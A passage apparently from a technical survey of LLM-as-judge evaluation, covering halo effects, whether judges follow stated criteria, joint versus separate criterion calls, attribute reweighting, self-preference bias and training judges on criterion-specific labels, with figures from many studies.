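| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% | 26.7% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

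When two judges pick different overall winners, they agree on which response has the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Correctness is also among the attributes that best predict overall verdicts. More generally, these judges tend to agree less on the attributes that carry more weight in the verdict. Their agreement averages 76.8% in the quarter of attributes with the largest weights, compared with 87.1% in the quarter with the smallest.

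The fall from 91.9% to 66.0% has two possible explanations. One is that judges see the answers differently, and those that disagree about which answer is correct tend to pick different winners. The other is that a judge's overall preference comes first and leaks into its correctness verdict, even though it gives that verdict in a separate call. In the leakage model, two judges with opposite general preferences *g* will give opposite correctness verdicts whenever *k* is large enough. Agreement on verbosity barely falls, which fits the view that concrete, descriptive items show the least halo, but it also fits the first explanation, because judges rarely choose a winner by length alone. Telling the two explanations apart would require trusted correctness labels for the pairs on which judges disagree.

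The wording of the question matters too. Judges that pick different winners agree 89.2% of the time on "Which answer has more hallucination?" but only 64.2% of the time on "Which answer is more factually accurate?", even though the questions look like opposites. The answer judged more factually accurate is the datasets' labelled winner 73.7% of the time. If hallucination were the reverse of accuracy, the answer judged to have more of it would be the labelled winner about 26% of the time, but it wins 44.9% of the time. The 73.7% and 44.9% figures come from different sets of pairs, which may explain part of the gap. Perhaps judges also assume that a longer answer, which makes more claims, contains more false ones.

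The judges also reported only which answer had more of an attribute. On care after a tooth extraction, 17 judges found advice to floss and keep the mouth moist more specific than a suggestion to see a doctor, and none found the reverse. Those comparisons don't show whether the advice was good. A judge could correctly identify the more specific answer and still misjudge which one has the *right* amount of detail. Only a few of the 87 attributes, such as correctness and instruction adherence, closely resemble the criteria in an overall-versus-criterion test.

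Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are accurate. When two judges both chose the answer that the dataset's label rejected, they agreed on 90.9% of attribute comparisons, close to the 92.2% when both matched the label. Eight of the 21 judges are Qwen models, which may share some mistakes.

### Different winners without any visible conflict

Differences in perception don't cause all the disagreement, because judges with identical readings sometimes pick different winners. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges both had stable readings on at least 20 attributes and agreed on every one, they still picked different winners in 14.5% of cases. When the judges disagreed on at least one attribute, they picked different winners in 21.8% of cases.

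Different weights could explain the 14.5% disagreement, but so could noise. If two judges had the same usual verdict and each departed from it at random in 8% of runs, they would disagree 14.7% of the time. That is close to the average flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Leaving out the two smallest judges lowers the 14.5% to about 12%.

The judges may also differ on attributes outside the 20 or more that they settled. When the threshold was 5 attributes, the judges picked different winners in 20.8% of cases without a visible conflict, compared with 7.5% when it was 40. Some of that drop probably reflects clearer differences between the answers, since pairs with many stable readings are likely to be easier to judge. A reading of 1 also doesn't show how far one answer leads, so two judges can agree that the friendly pasta answer is less accurate but disagree about how serious the error is.

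### Do the weights really differ?

The fitted weights are better evidence that judges have different priorities. Weights fitted on two halves of the same judge's data correlate at 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the judge, while weights from different judges correlate at only 0.61 on average. To estimate how much of that gap could come from estimation error, Cao and colleagues simulated 19 judges that kept their own readings but shared one set of weights. The weights fitted to these simulated judges correlated at 0.94. On 85 of the 87 attributes, the real weights varied more than this simulation could explain.

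They then replaced each judge's readings with the majority direction among the 19 judges for each attribute and fitted the weights again. The regression predicted each judge's verdicts almost as well as before (82.0%), and the judges' weights still correlated at only 0.575. All 19 judges gave correctness a positive weight, but Gemma-4-31B gave instruction adherence a larger one, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. Mistral-Small-24B gave formatting its largest positive weight, although an extra system prompt in its overall task may have contributed.

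Sharing the readings doesn't completely separate priorities from perception, though. If a judge weighs only correctness but is bad at finding errors, its verdicts will often go against the majority's correctness readings, so the regression will give correctness a small weight. Fitting on the judge's own readings has the opposite problem, because halo can inflate the weight on correctness just as it inflates schematic adherence. In those fits, "strategy quality" has the second-largest positive weight averaged over the 19 judges, and the term is vague enough to be another name for overall quality.

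In another test, Cao and colleagues replaced either a judge's weights or its readings with those of another judge. Using Qwen3.5-27B's weights lowered the accuracy of the judge's predicted verdicts from 82.2% to 79.9%. Replacing the readings while keeping the judge's own weights lowered it to 73.9%. The larger drop does not by itself show that perception matters more, because replacing the readings changes up to 87 numbers on every pair, while replacing the weights changes a single list of 87 numbers. Cao and colleagues warn against treating the two losses as each part's share of the cause.

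Human ratings also suggest that raters can see the same answers very differently on evaluative criteria. Pan and colleagues applied their rule, which withholds a verdict when criteria conflict, to the human scores in MultiPref. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule's winner contradicted a rater's overall preference 0.6% of the time when the rule used that rater's own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of other raters' scores. Only the scores changed, so they account for all the extra contradictions. However, a rater's own criterion scores may also contain halo, which would lower the 0.6% figure by pulling those scores toward the rater's overall preference.

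### Changing the weights from outside

If a judge's readings are useful but its weights are wrong for a task, a developer can keep the readings and replace the weights. Cao and colleagues did this by fitting the regression to each dataset's reference labels instead of the judge's own verdicts. The labels record human preferences in some datasets, and AI preferences or known right answers in others. The new weights then decide the winner, without any change to the judge.

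Averaged over all 357 combinations of judge and dataset, agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. Average agreement rose for every judge and on 15 of the 17 datasets. The largest gain, 29.4 points, was on RM-Bench, but it should be discounted because the sample contained only pairs in which the right answer was plain and the wrong one was elaborate. The longer answer was the right one in just 3.8% of these pairs, so a regression could do extremely well by learning to prefer short, unformatted answers. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points.

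Winning answers in other datasets also tend to share particular habits. The more verbose answer is the labelled winner 79% of the time in Nectar and 27% in PPE Best-of-K, so weights that suit one would do badly on the other. The weights therefore had to be fitted separately for each dataset, and some of the gain comes from learning how a dataset's answers and labels were produced.

On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, reweighting lowered the average by 2.35 points. Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%, so its overall verdict must have contained information that its 87 readings, or their weighted sum, did not capture. When a judge can already work out which answer is right, a weighted sum of separate readings can evidently do worse than its overall verdict. The dataset also had few stable readings and only 463 training pairs for estimating the 87 weights.

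### How much control does a rubric give?

A rubric is the more common way to tell a judge what matters. For four judges, Cao and colleagues took the six attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, on each dataset and turned them into written criteria for an overall verdict. They compared this rubric with reweighting the same six attributes. The table shows agreement with the reference labels.

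| Judge | Unchanged | Rubric with six criteria | Six attributes reweighted | All 87 reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 69.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 71.58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 74.29% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 72.04% |

The rubric helped all four judges, but three of them gained 1.8 to 2.8 points more from reweighting. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods worked about equally well. Reweighting has a slight advantage in this comparison because it uses twelve readings per pair (six attributes in two orders), while the rubric prompt produces an overall verdict directly. Some of the difference may come from the extra readings and the removal of unstable ones.

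To see whether the rubric had changed the judges' priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted weights to the verdicts given under the rubric and compared them with weights fitted to the reference labels. They scored how closely the two sets of weights pointed in the same direction, with 100 as a perfect match. With the rubric, the score rose from 51 to 72 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 60 to 74 for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose by only 2 for Llama-4-Scout and fell from 59 to 54 for Qwen3.5-4B, even though Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy improved more than any other judge's.

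A low match on this measure doesn't prove that a judge weighs attributes badly. The six-attribute regressions scored only 57 to 60, largely because they give the other 81 attributes no weight, yet they were more accurate than the rubric for three judges. The rubric may also have changed how the judges read the answers. If it had changed only the weights, the judges' original attribute readings should have predicted the new verdicts about as well as the old ones, but their accuracy fell by 2.6 to 3.5 points. Testing this would require collecting the attribute readings again with the rubric in the prompt.

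The fine-tuning results are more mixed than the overall gain suggests. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning, which updates the judge's parameters on labelled examples, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. For three judges, reweighting needed only 32 pairs to do so. With all the training data, fine-tuning beat reweighting by 1.4 to 3.5 points on the three Qwen judges but trailed it by 3.6 on Llama-4-Scout. A fine-tuned judge can learn to weigh attributes differently from one prompt to the next, which a single list of weights can't do, but it needs enough examples. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

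Rubrics often don't set weights for their criteria. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, prompts the judge with a list of criteria and the instruction to "use your judgment" in weighing those that matter for the pair being compared.

Pan and colleagues give an example of a rubric that allows opposite verdicts, depending on how its criteria are weighted. Two answers respond to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions cost, and the other picks one option in at most 12 words. The first answer meets the first two of the rubric's four criteria, and the second meets the other two. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the first two criteria carry 70% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if they carry 30%.

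They also told six open-weight judges which answer was better on each of five criteria, so the judges did not have to assess the answers themselves. The judges only had to apply the rule for conflicts, with no reasoning step. They handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but declared a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same answer after the labels were swapped, and that answer was always ahead on more criteria. These judges were counting each criterion as one vote, which the prompt had expressly forbidden.

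Reasoning nearly eliminated this when the rule was explicit, but it can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts when it had the actual answers and a rubric with no rule for conflicts.

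## Should criteria be judged together or one at a time?

A judge can receive all the criteria and return all its verdicts in one joint call, or it can receive one criterion at a time in separate calls. Feuer and colleagues' judges gave five criterion scores and an overall verdict in one reply, while Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute in its own call.

The main argument for separate calls is that a language model produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on what the reply already contains. If a judge has just written that the friendly pasta answer wins on helpfulness, that verdict is part of its input when it gets to correctness. Separate calls prevent this carry-over and also make it harder for a judge to overlook one criterion in a long list.

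The argument for judging criteria together is that each criterion helps show what the others cover. A judge asked only about correctness can credit the friendly answer's good advice only in the correctness verdict. If the prompt also asks about helpfulness, the judge can give the credit there instead.

Joint calls are also cheaper, though the saving is smaller than the drop in the number of calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran three judges both ways on 5,003 text-criterion pairs. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the cost came from the tokens the judges wrote, and a judge has to write something about every criterion either way.

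### Carry-over within a call

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score SummEval's summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, while human experts' scores for the same two qualities correlated at only 0.315.

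That gap probably exaggerates the carry-over. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation for any other score to correlate with. GPT-4 might also have given similar scores for the two qualities in separate calls, because a halo effect can occur even when the scores aren't in the same reply.

A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the order of the criteria. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored coherence first, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.400. The correlation was 0.391 when coherence came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last. Scoring other criteria first seems to have made the coherence scores a little worse, but the effect doesn't grow steadily with the number of criteria scored before it.

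These are old models. The more recent *LLM Judges as Raters* compared the two designs directly and found that separate calls roughly halved the halo in essay scores. Less halo doesn't guarantee better scores, because a judge could also produce less correlated scores by making more random errors.

### Which design is more accurate?

Three studies from 2026 compared the accuracy of joint and separate calls, and they disagree.

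Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on checklist items that an answer either meets or doesn't. They measured each judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met items and its accuracy on unmet items, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged one item per call and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once.

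Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, the judge chose answer A, answer B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When the judges also had to write a rationale before each verdict, all twelve did worse with a separate call for each criterion.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used nine sets of human-labelled texts, including chemistry answers, medical conversations, learner essays and chatbot dialogues. On average, it found little difference between judging criteria together and judging them one at a time.

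| Study and judge | Measure | Separate calls minus joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Pan, Lin and colleagues, GPT-4.1, no reasoning | Balanced accuracy | +12.1 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning | Balanced accuracy | +11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no reasoning | Balanced accuracy | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Balanced accuracy | +7.5 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, 12 judges, no rationale | Macro-F1 | −0.2 |
| 12 judges, with rationale | Macro-F1 | −3.0 |
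| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna | Accuracy | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Accuracy | −0.3 |

The small advantage for joint calls in the last three rows comes largely from the learner essays. There, joint calls raised Luna's accuracy from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%. Both judges had been marking the essays much more harshly than the human raters, and joint calls made them somewhat more lenient, which can raise accuracy without improving their judgment of each trait. Luna's accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Without the essays, joint calls were 0.5 points worse for Luna, 0.7 worse for Gemini and 1.2 better for DeepSeek, and none of these differences is statistically significant.

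Pan, Lin and colleagues also tested whether the design affects how much judges differ from one another. They had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same small model's answers. With joint calls and no reasoning, the model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o, a gap of 25 points. With separate calls and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%, a gap of 12 points. Because the second setup also added reasoning, the smaller gap can't be attributed to separate calls alone. Closer agreement between judges also doesn't necessarily mean that their grades are more accurate.

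### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict probably comes from how Pan, Lin and colleagues chose their items. They started with 20,685 checklist items and had four models judge each whole checklist in one call. They then discarded every item on which all four models agreed, so the 3,486 items in the final benchmark are ones the models disagreed on in joint calls.

Suppose joint calls cause persistent errors on 100 of 1,000 items, perhaps because judges skim long lists, and separate calls cause them on a different 100, perhaps because the judge lacks context. The two designs are equally accurate. But if a benchmark keeps only the items on which joint judges disagreed, it will keep many of the first 100 and few of the second, so separate calls will look much better.

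The reference labels may have had a similar effect. In *RUBRICEVAL*, models produced the labels by judging the disputed items again one by one, and two stronger models settled the remaining disputes. These labels matched human ones on 85% of a sample of 160. In *PRIMEAPE*, one person labelled all five criteria for a pair in one sitting, and someone else reviewed the result. If the annotator's general impression affected several labels, a judge influenced by the same impression would match them better. On each benchmark, the design that did better resembles the way the labels were produced. This could be a coincidence, but it weakens both results as evidence of which design follows the criterion better.

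Mikhailov and colleagues also chose their prompts by how well they worked in joint calls, and collected only one reply from each judge for each pair. Because all twelve judges showed the loss, neither choice is likely to explain it, though the way they chose prompts could have contributed.

The tasks also differ in how broad their criteria are. A typical checklist item might be whether a text has exactly two sentences. A judge that considers this item alone and explains its answer will probably count the sentences, and other items can only distract it. Truthfulness is much broader, and people called 72.4% of the *PRIMEAPE* pairs ties on it. A judge that has to write a paragraph about truthfulness alone may search for a difference and find one that people would consider trivial.

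The effect of rationales fits this explanation. Rationales raised the judges' average score by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 in separate calls, where they were twice as long (about 65 words or word fragments, compared with 33). The loss in separate calls was largest for truthfulness (4.6 points), while naturalness and overall quality hardly changed. But Mikhailov and colleagues didn't test whether the longer rationales caused the loss. If the longer rationales lowered scores by turning ties into wins, the loss might disappear in a test without ties.

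The gain from rationales in joint calls came from three weak judges that often failed to return a readable verdict. Asking for rationales raised their share of readable verdicts by 10.9 percentage points, and their scores rose by an average of 7.0 points. The average over all twelve judges rose by only 1.4 points, so the other nine must have lost an average of about half a point. The advantage of joint calls with rationales is therefore probably smaller than 3.0 points for judges that reliably follow the output format.

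Rationales don't explain the whole conflict, though, because separate calls outperformed joint calls by about as much in *RUBRICEVAL* without reasoning as with it. The number of criteria doesn't explain it either, because the nine sets in the decision-model study include dialogues with ten criteria each, and none of the three judges was significantly better or worse on them with separate calls.

The age of the judges may matter more. The judges in the decision-model study are much newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B. They reason before they answer and may work through a list item by item without being told to. For current judges, that study is the best guide of the three. It gave both designs the same criterion texts, used human labels and didn't select items by how judges had handled them. The two runs took place eight days apart, so a model update could have affected the comparison, but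 to hide a real difference between the designs, it would have had to cancel out that difference in most of the nine sets.

### What the scores can hide

Macro-F1, the measure in *PRIMEAPE*, gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. It first calculates a score for each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each label, precision is how often the judge is right when it gives that label, and recall is the share of cases with that label that it finds. F1 combines the two, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over the labels A, B and tie. On the safety criterion, 94.6% of the human labels are ties, so recall for A and B depends on only about 119 pairs in total. A few changed verdicts on those pairs can move macro-F1 by several points.

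*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain accuracy has the opposite weakness. The benchmark has 653 constraints, each labelled as met, partly met or not met. One prompt asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer has two grammatical sentences but uses the letter several times. The answers fully meet 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that labels every constraint "met" is right 85% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 31%. Lee, Koh and colleagues found that judges with strong overall results weren't always equally good at spotting the rarer failures.

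*MCJudgeBench* gives the judge the whole list of constraints and has it return a separate label for each in a single call. The results measure how well judges keep constraints apart when grading them together, but can't show whether separate calls would do better.

Neither accuracy nor macro-F1 shows whether a judge overrides its general preference. In the earlier invented test, the judge's correctness verdicts were right on 133 of the 140 pairs where its overall pick was the more correct answer, and on 24 of the 60 conflict pairs. Suppose those verdicts came from separate calls, and that in joint calls the overall verdict sometimes influences the correctness verdict. The judge might then get 137 right in the first group and 20 in the second. Its accuracy would still be 78.5%, but its accuracy on conflict pairs would fall from 40% to 33%.

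In *PRIMEAPE*, people preferred one answer on some specific criteria and the other answer on others in only 225 pairs, or 10.2%. One design could be 9 points less accurate than another on those pairs and 1 point more accurate on the rest, and the two would still have about the same overall accuracy.

The decision-model study shows that joint and separate calls can be similarly accurate and still often give different verdicts. Luna's verdicts differed between the two designs 24.3% of the time, DeepSeek's 22.6% and Gemini's 11.6%. Some of this is noise, since rerunning the same joint calls on a sample of the texts changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts, respectively. On that sample, switching between the designs changed a further 9.5% of Luna's verdicts, 10.3% of DeepSeek's and 3.5% of Gemini's. The changes must have gone in both directions, because average accuracy barely moved.

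### What separate calls leave in place

Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents earlier verdicts from influencing later ones, but the judge still forms an impression when it reads the answers. The Apertus data used a separate request for each of its four criteria, and the scores still correlated at 0.838 or more.

A judge's preference for its own writing is one such impression. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions are simple enough for a program to check, such as a ban on commas. They looked at instructions that an answer had definitely failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

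self-preference ratio = share of failures passed in the judge's own answers / average share passed in unrelated models' answers

In separate calls, Qwen3-235B passed 52 of the 65 failures in its own answers (80%), compared with an average of 62% for unrelated models. Its ratio was 1.30, where 1 would mean no self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues compared judging each instruction in a separate call with three other designs. In one, the judge gave a verdict on every instruction in a joint call. In another, it gave only an overall score, such as "2/3", for the share of instructions the answer had followed. In the third, it chose which of two answers followed the instructions better. Self-preference was clearly strongest when the judge compared two answers. It was about as strong with an overall score as with verdicts on individual instructions, and slightly stronger with separate calls than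 with joint ones.

They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer. The difference is too small to be strong evidence, especially as only two of the nine open-weight judges had a ratio clearly above 1 in separate calls. Still, it goes against the idea that asking about one criterion at a time always reduces bias.

Self-preference can also make overall and single-criterion verdicts differ for reasons unrelated to the criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 5.7 points on overall quality but 1.7 on safety. If a judge picks its own answer overall and the other answer on safety, it may be applying the safety criterion, or the safety question may simply reduce its self-preference.

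### Separate labels from people

Human annotators in one study agreed more often when they judged criteria separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training models to be both helpful and harmless, collected separate labels for the two qualities. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.00% of the helpfulness labels and 66.53% of the safety labels, but on only 61.65% of single overall preferences. If both answers won equally often and there were no ties, these figures would correspond to kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23.

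People can disagree more when they give a single preference, because they can weigh the two qualities differently. The seven people in Cao and colleagues' study agreed far more about attributes than about which answer was better.

This supports asking about named criteria, but it doesn't show whether people should label them together or in separate sittings. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are more accurate, because annotators can share a halo effect. A follow-up, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), found that models trained on separate labels did significantly better than models trained on single preferences. The training on separate labels also used a second model to measure harm and a constraint to limit it, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

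### Choosing a design for the test

A test that compares overall and single-criterion verdicts should normally collect them in separate calls, even if separate calls are no more accurate than joint ones. In a joint call, the judge can copy its overall verdict into the correctness verdict, or choose an overall verdict that fits the criterion verdicts it has just given. Agreement between the two could then come from the judge's preference or from the influence of the earlier verdict on the later one.

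Mixing the designs would be worse than using either one throughout. If a researcher asked for the overall verdict alone and then for five criterion verdicts in a joint call, they couldn't tell which disagreements came from the criterion and which from the design. In the decision-model study, switching designs changed between 3.5% and 10.3% of verdicts beyond ordinary noise. At those rates, switching would change 7 to 21 verdicts across the 200 pairs in the invented example, where the judge's overall and correctness verdicts differed on only 31 pairs. The study's judges mostly chose between several score levels, so a choice between two answers might change less often.

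The overall and criterion prompts should also treat rationales alike, since rationales affected some criteria more than others in *PRIMEAPE*.

If a judge will give all its verdicts in one call when it is in use, the test should include joint calls, with separate calls on the same pairs for comparison. If the judge overrides its overall preference on 60% of conflict pairs in separate calls but only 45% in joint calls, and the gap is larger than the variation between reruns, then putting the criteria together makes it worse at following them. Varying the order of the criteria would help show whether earlier verdicts are responsible. If correctness verdicts are better when correctness comes first, the developer can put it first, or give it a call of its own and keep the other criteria together.

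The number of calls matters most when there are many criteria. With 200 pairs, two orders and five runs, an overall verdict and five criterion verdicts take 12,000 separate calls or 2,000 joint ones. A researcher who can't make separate calls for every pair can make them for the conflict pairs and a random sample of the others, since most of the remaining pairs would provide little evidence of whether the judge follows the criterion.

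## Can a judge be trained to follow a stated criterion?

Changing the prompt does not reliably make a judge follow a criterion. Stricter wording helped one of Uyar's two judges on the biographies and hurt the other. Refitting the weights, as Cao and colleagues did, can correct the final verdict without changing the judge. Training does change the judge, but whether it then follows criteria depends mostly on what the training labels record.

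### One label per pair

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers with a single label, for the answer that people preferred overall. Training usually minimises

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ turns the difference into a probability. If annotators preferred the friendly pasta answer, every training step on that pair raises its score relative to the curt one. Adding "judge by correctness" to the prompt makes no difference if the label stays the same, because a model that ignores those words fits the labels perfectly well. This may be why Multi-Crit's fine-tuned judges matched so few conflicts.

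Jia and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on their LMArena pairs without any criteria. On new topics, its agreement with the voters rose from 59.5% to 64.6%, so its accuracy under criteria that favour the answer voters rejected fell from 40.5% to 35.4%.

Judges that write out criteria before they choose a winner can have the same problem. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained such judges with reinforcement learning. The judge produces several evaluations of each pair, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final winner, a judge that writes "A is better" under every criterion gets full reward whenever A is the labelled winner. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that this reward gives equal credit to every part of the evaluation,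 so the judge gets no direct guidance on choosing or weighing criteria.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate model, called a probe, to compare two answers on one criterion. The probe isn't given the judge's other verdicts or its final choice. They gave the judge extra reward based on the share of its criterion verdicts that matched the probe's. They also rewarded evaluations that became more likely when the judge was given a good reference rubric. The table shows accuracy on pairs with detailed human feedback.

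| Training | Final verdict | Criterion verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the final verdict only | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Full method without the probe | 75.6% | 56.5% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final verdict improved that verdict but made the criterion verdicts worse. Adding the probe to the rest of the method improved the criterion verdicts by 9.3 points but the final verdict by only 1.1, so a developer tracking only final accuracy would hardly have noticed the improvement.

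The criterion figures are less certain than the final ones. Each judge wrote its own criteria, and only those that matched a point in the human feedback counted, so the judges were scored on somewhat different criteria. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did the matching. The probe may also have a halo effect. It was trained on a large model's evaluations, which gave the criterion verdicts and the final choice in one reply, so it may have picked up any leakage in those verdicts.

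### Labels that change with the criterion

The most direct remedy is to train the judge on the same two answers several times, with a label that depends on the criterion. Jia and colleagues trained the copy of Qwen3-4B this way, and it reached about 97% whichever answer the criteria favoured. It did as well on categories of criteria left out of training. Smaller models scored lower. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 92.9% in both directions, and one with 0.6 billion reached only 68.4% and 63.8%.

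The format mattered too. A version that scored each answer separately, with the criterion in its prompt, reached only 78.4% and 76.0%. Many criteria, such as "more detailed", are easier to apply with both answers side by side.

In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) had people label pairs of generated images and also write the criteria, instead of taking them from GPT-4o. For each pair, one annotator proposed five criteria, such as the realism of the lighting or the texture of wood, and others revised the list until three in a row had nothing to change. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion, and then overall. Labels stayed in the data only if more than 70% of annotators agreed. The final dataset has 23,378 image pairs with 94,572 labelled criteria.

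Qian and colleagues trained the model first to write suitable criteria for a pair of images, then to choose the better image under one criterion, several criteria or the word "overall". On a held-out test set, it was right on 69.7% of single-criterion comparisons, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5 and 51.1% for HPSv3, a reward model trained on overall preferences. Its lead over HPSv3 was 18.6 points on single-criterion comparisons but only 5.9 on overall preference (79.1% against 73.2%), as one would expect if the new labels had taught it something about criteria. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered single-criterion accuracy by 2.5 points, so learning to write criteria seems to help a little with applying them.

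### Learning from written principles

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted a reward model that could apply principles it had not been trained on. They wrote 200 principles covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, including one that favours clear and concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a new benchmark, RABench.

For each principle and user prompt, ten language models wrote answers meant to follow the principle. Four strong models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking in which enough of these four models, for instance three, agreed on the order of every pair of answers. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists for training, without human labels. For RABench, two people checked every ranking, and a ranking was kept only if both accepted it.

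The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, read the principle, reasoned about the answers, then scored and ranked them. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the consensus, with larger penalties for reversing two answers that were far apart in quality. Its accuracy on RABench's pairs rose from 71.3% to 81.9%. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%, but it was one of the four models whose rankings produced the labels, which gave it an advantage.

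The training method mattered as much as the data. Training the model to imitate correct evaluations of the same lists, without reinforcement learning, gave an accuracy of 62.3%, well below that of the untrained model. Yu and colleagues suspect that imitation led it to memorise its training examples. The finished judge's accuracy fell to 73.9% when its written reasoning was switched off.

They also tested the judge on RM-Bench's hard comparisons of substance against style. With a principle that put factual accuracy before presentation, it got 84.4% right, compared with 74.4% for the untrained model. But the principle never changed, so a judge with a fixed preference for accuracy would do just as well. Running the same pairs with a principle that favours elaborate formatting would show whether the judge was following it.

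### Editing the answer

Judges that pass or fail single answers usually learn from examples that differ in many ways. If the passing answers are also longer, the judge may learn to pass long answers. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by giving each training answer a counterpart with the opposite label.

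One of their examples asks how to pickpocket a stranger, and the criterion is that an answer must not contain harmful or inappropriate content. The original answer fails because it says that the thief has to be within ten feet of the victim, who must not be looking. DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote an answer that should pass. It refuses because pickpocketing is illegal and instead offers advice on protecting one's belongings. DeepSeek-R1 compared the two answers in both orders and chose the refusal both times, so the pair went into the training data. If it had chosen the original answer even once, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have had to try again.

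The judge was then trained to decide whether a single answer passes and to choose which of two answers passes. In use, it only judges single answers.

Zangooei and colleagues intended the two answers to differ only in whether they meet the criterion, and to match in style and length. But in the pickpocket pair, the refusal is almost 50% longer and much more formal, and it changes the subject. The original answer also reads more like the rules of a video game than advice to a thief. A judge could get this pair right by learning to pass refusals, a rule that works only when the question is dangerous.

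They trained a separate adapter (a set of added weights) for each of six criteria. Qwen3-8B's average macro-F1 rose from 74.5 to 87.9 with ordinary labelled examples, and to 90.4 when they added the edited pairs, so most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best general model they tested without training, scored 78.6. The extra 2.5 points may not all come from the contrast between answers, because adding the pairs nearly doubled the number of training examples. The judge made four passes over the data in both cases, so it also processed nearly twice as many examples in total.

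The correctness criterion, which improved from 94.5 to 97.7, has another weakness. Each of its questions has a right and a wrong answer, and one could be in the training set and the other in the test set. A generated counterpart to the training answer might then closely resemble the test answer.

### Choosing criteria and applying them

A judge can fail because it has the wrong criteria or because it misapplies the right ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, separated these two causes by giving the same judges different rubrics. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, many with a rejected answer that was much longer, better formatted or more confident than the preferred one. For each pair, annotators saw only the user's instruction and wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions.

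The table shows how often four of the judges chose the preferred answer, and the average over all seven.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Average of seven | 50.4% | 56.2% | 82.6% |

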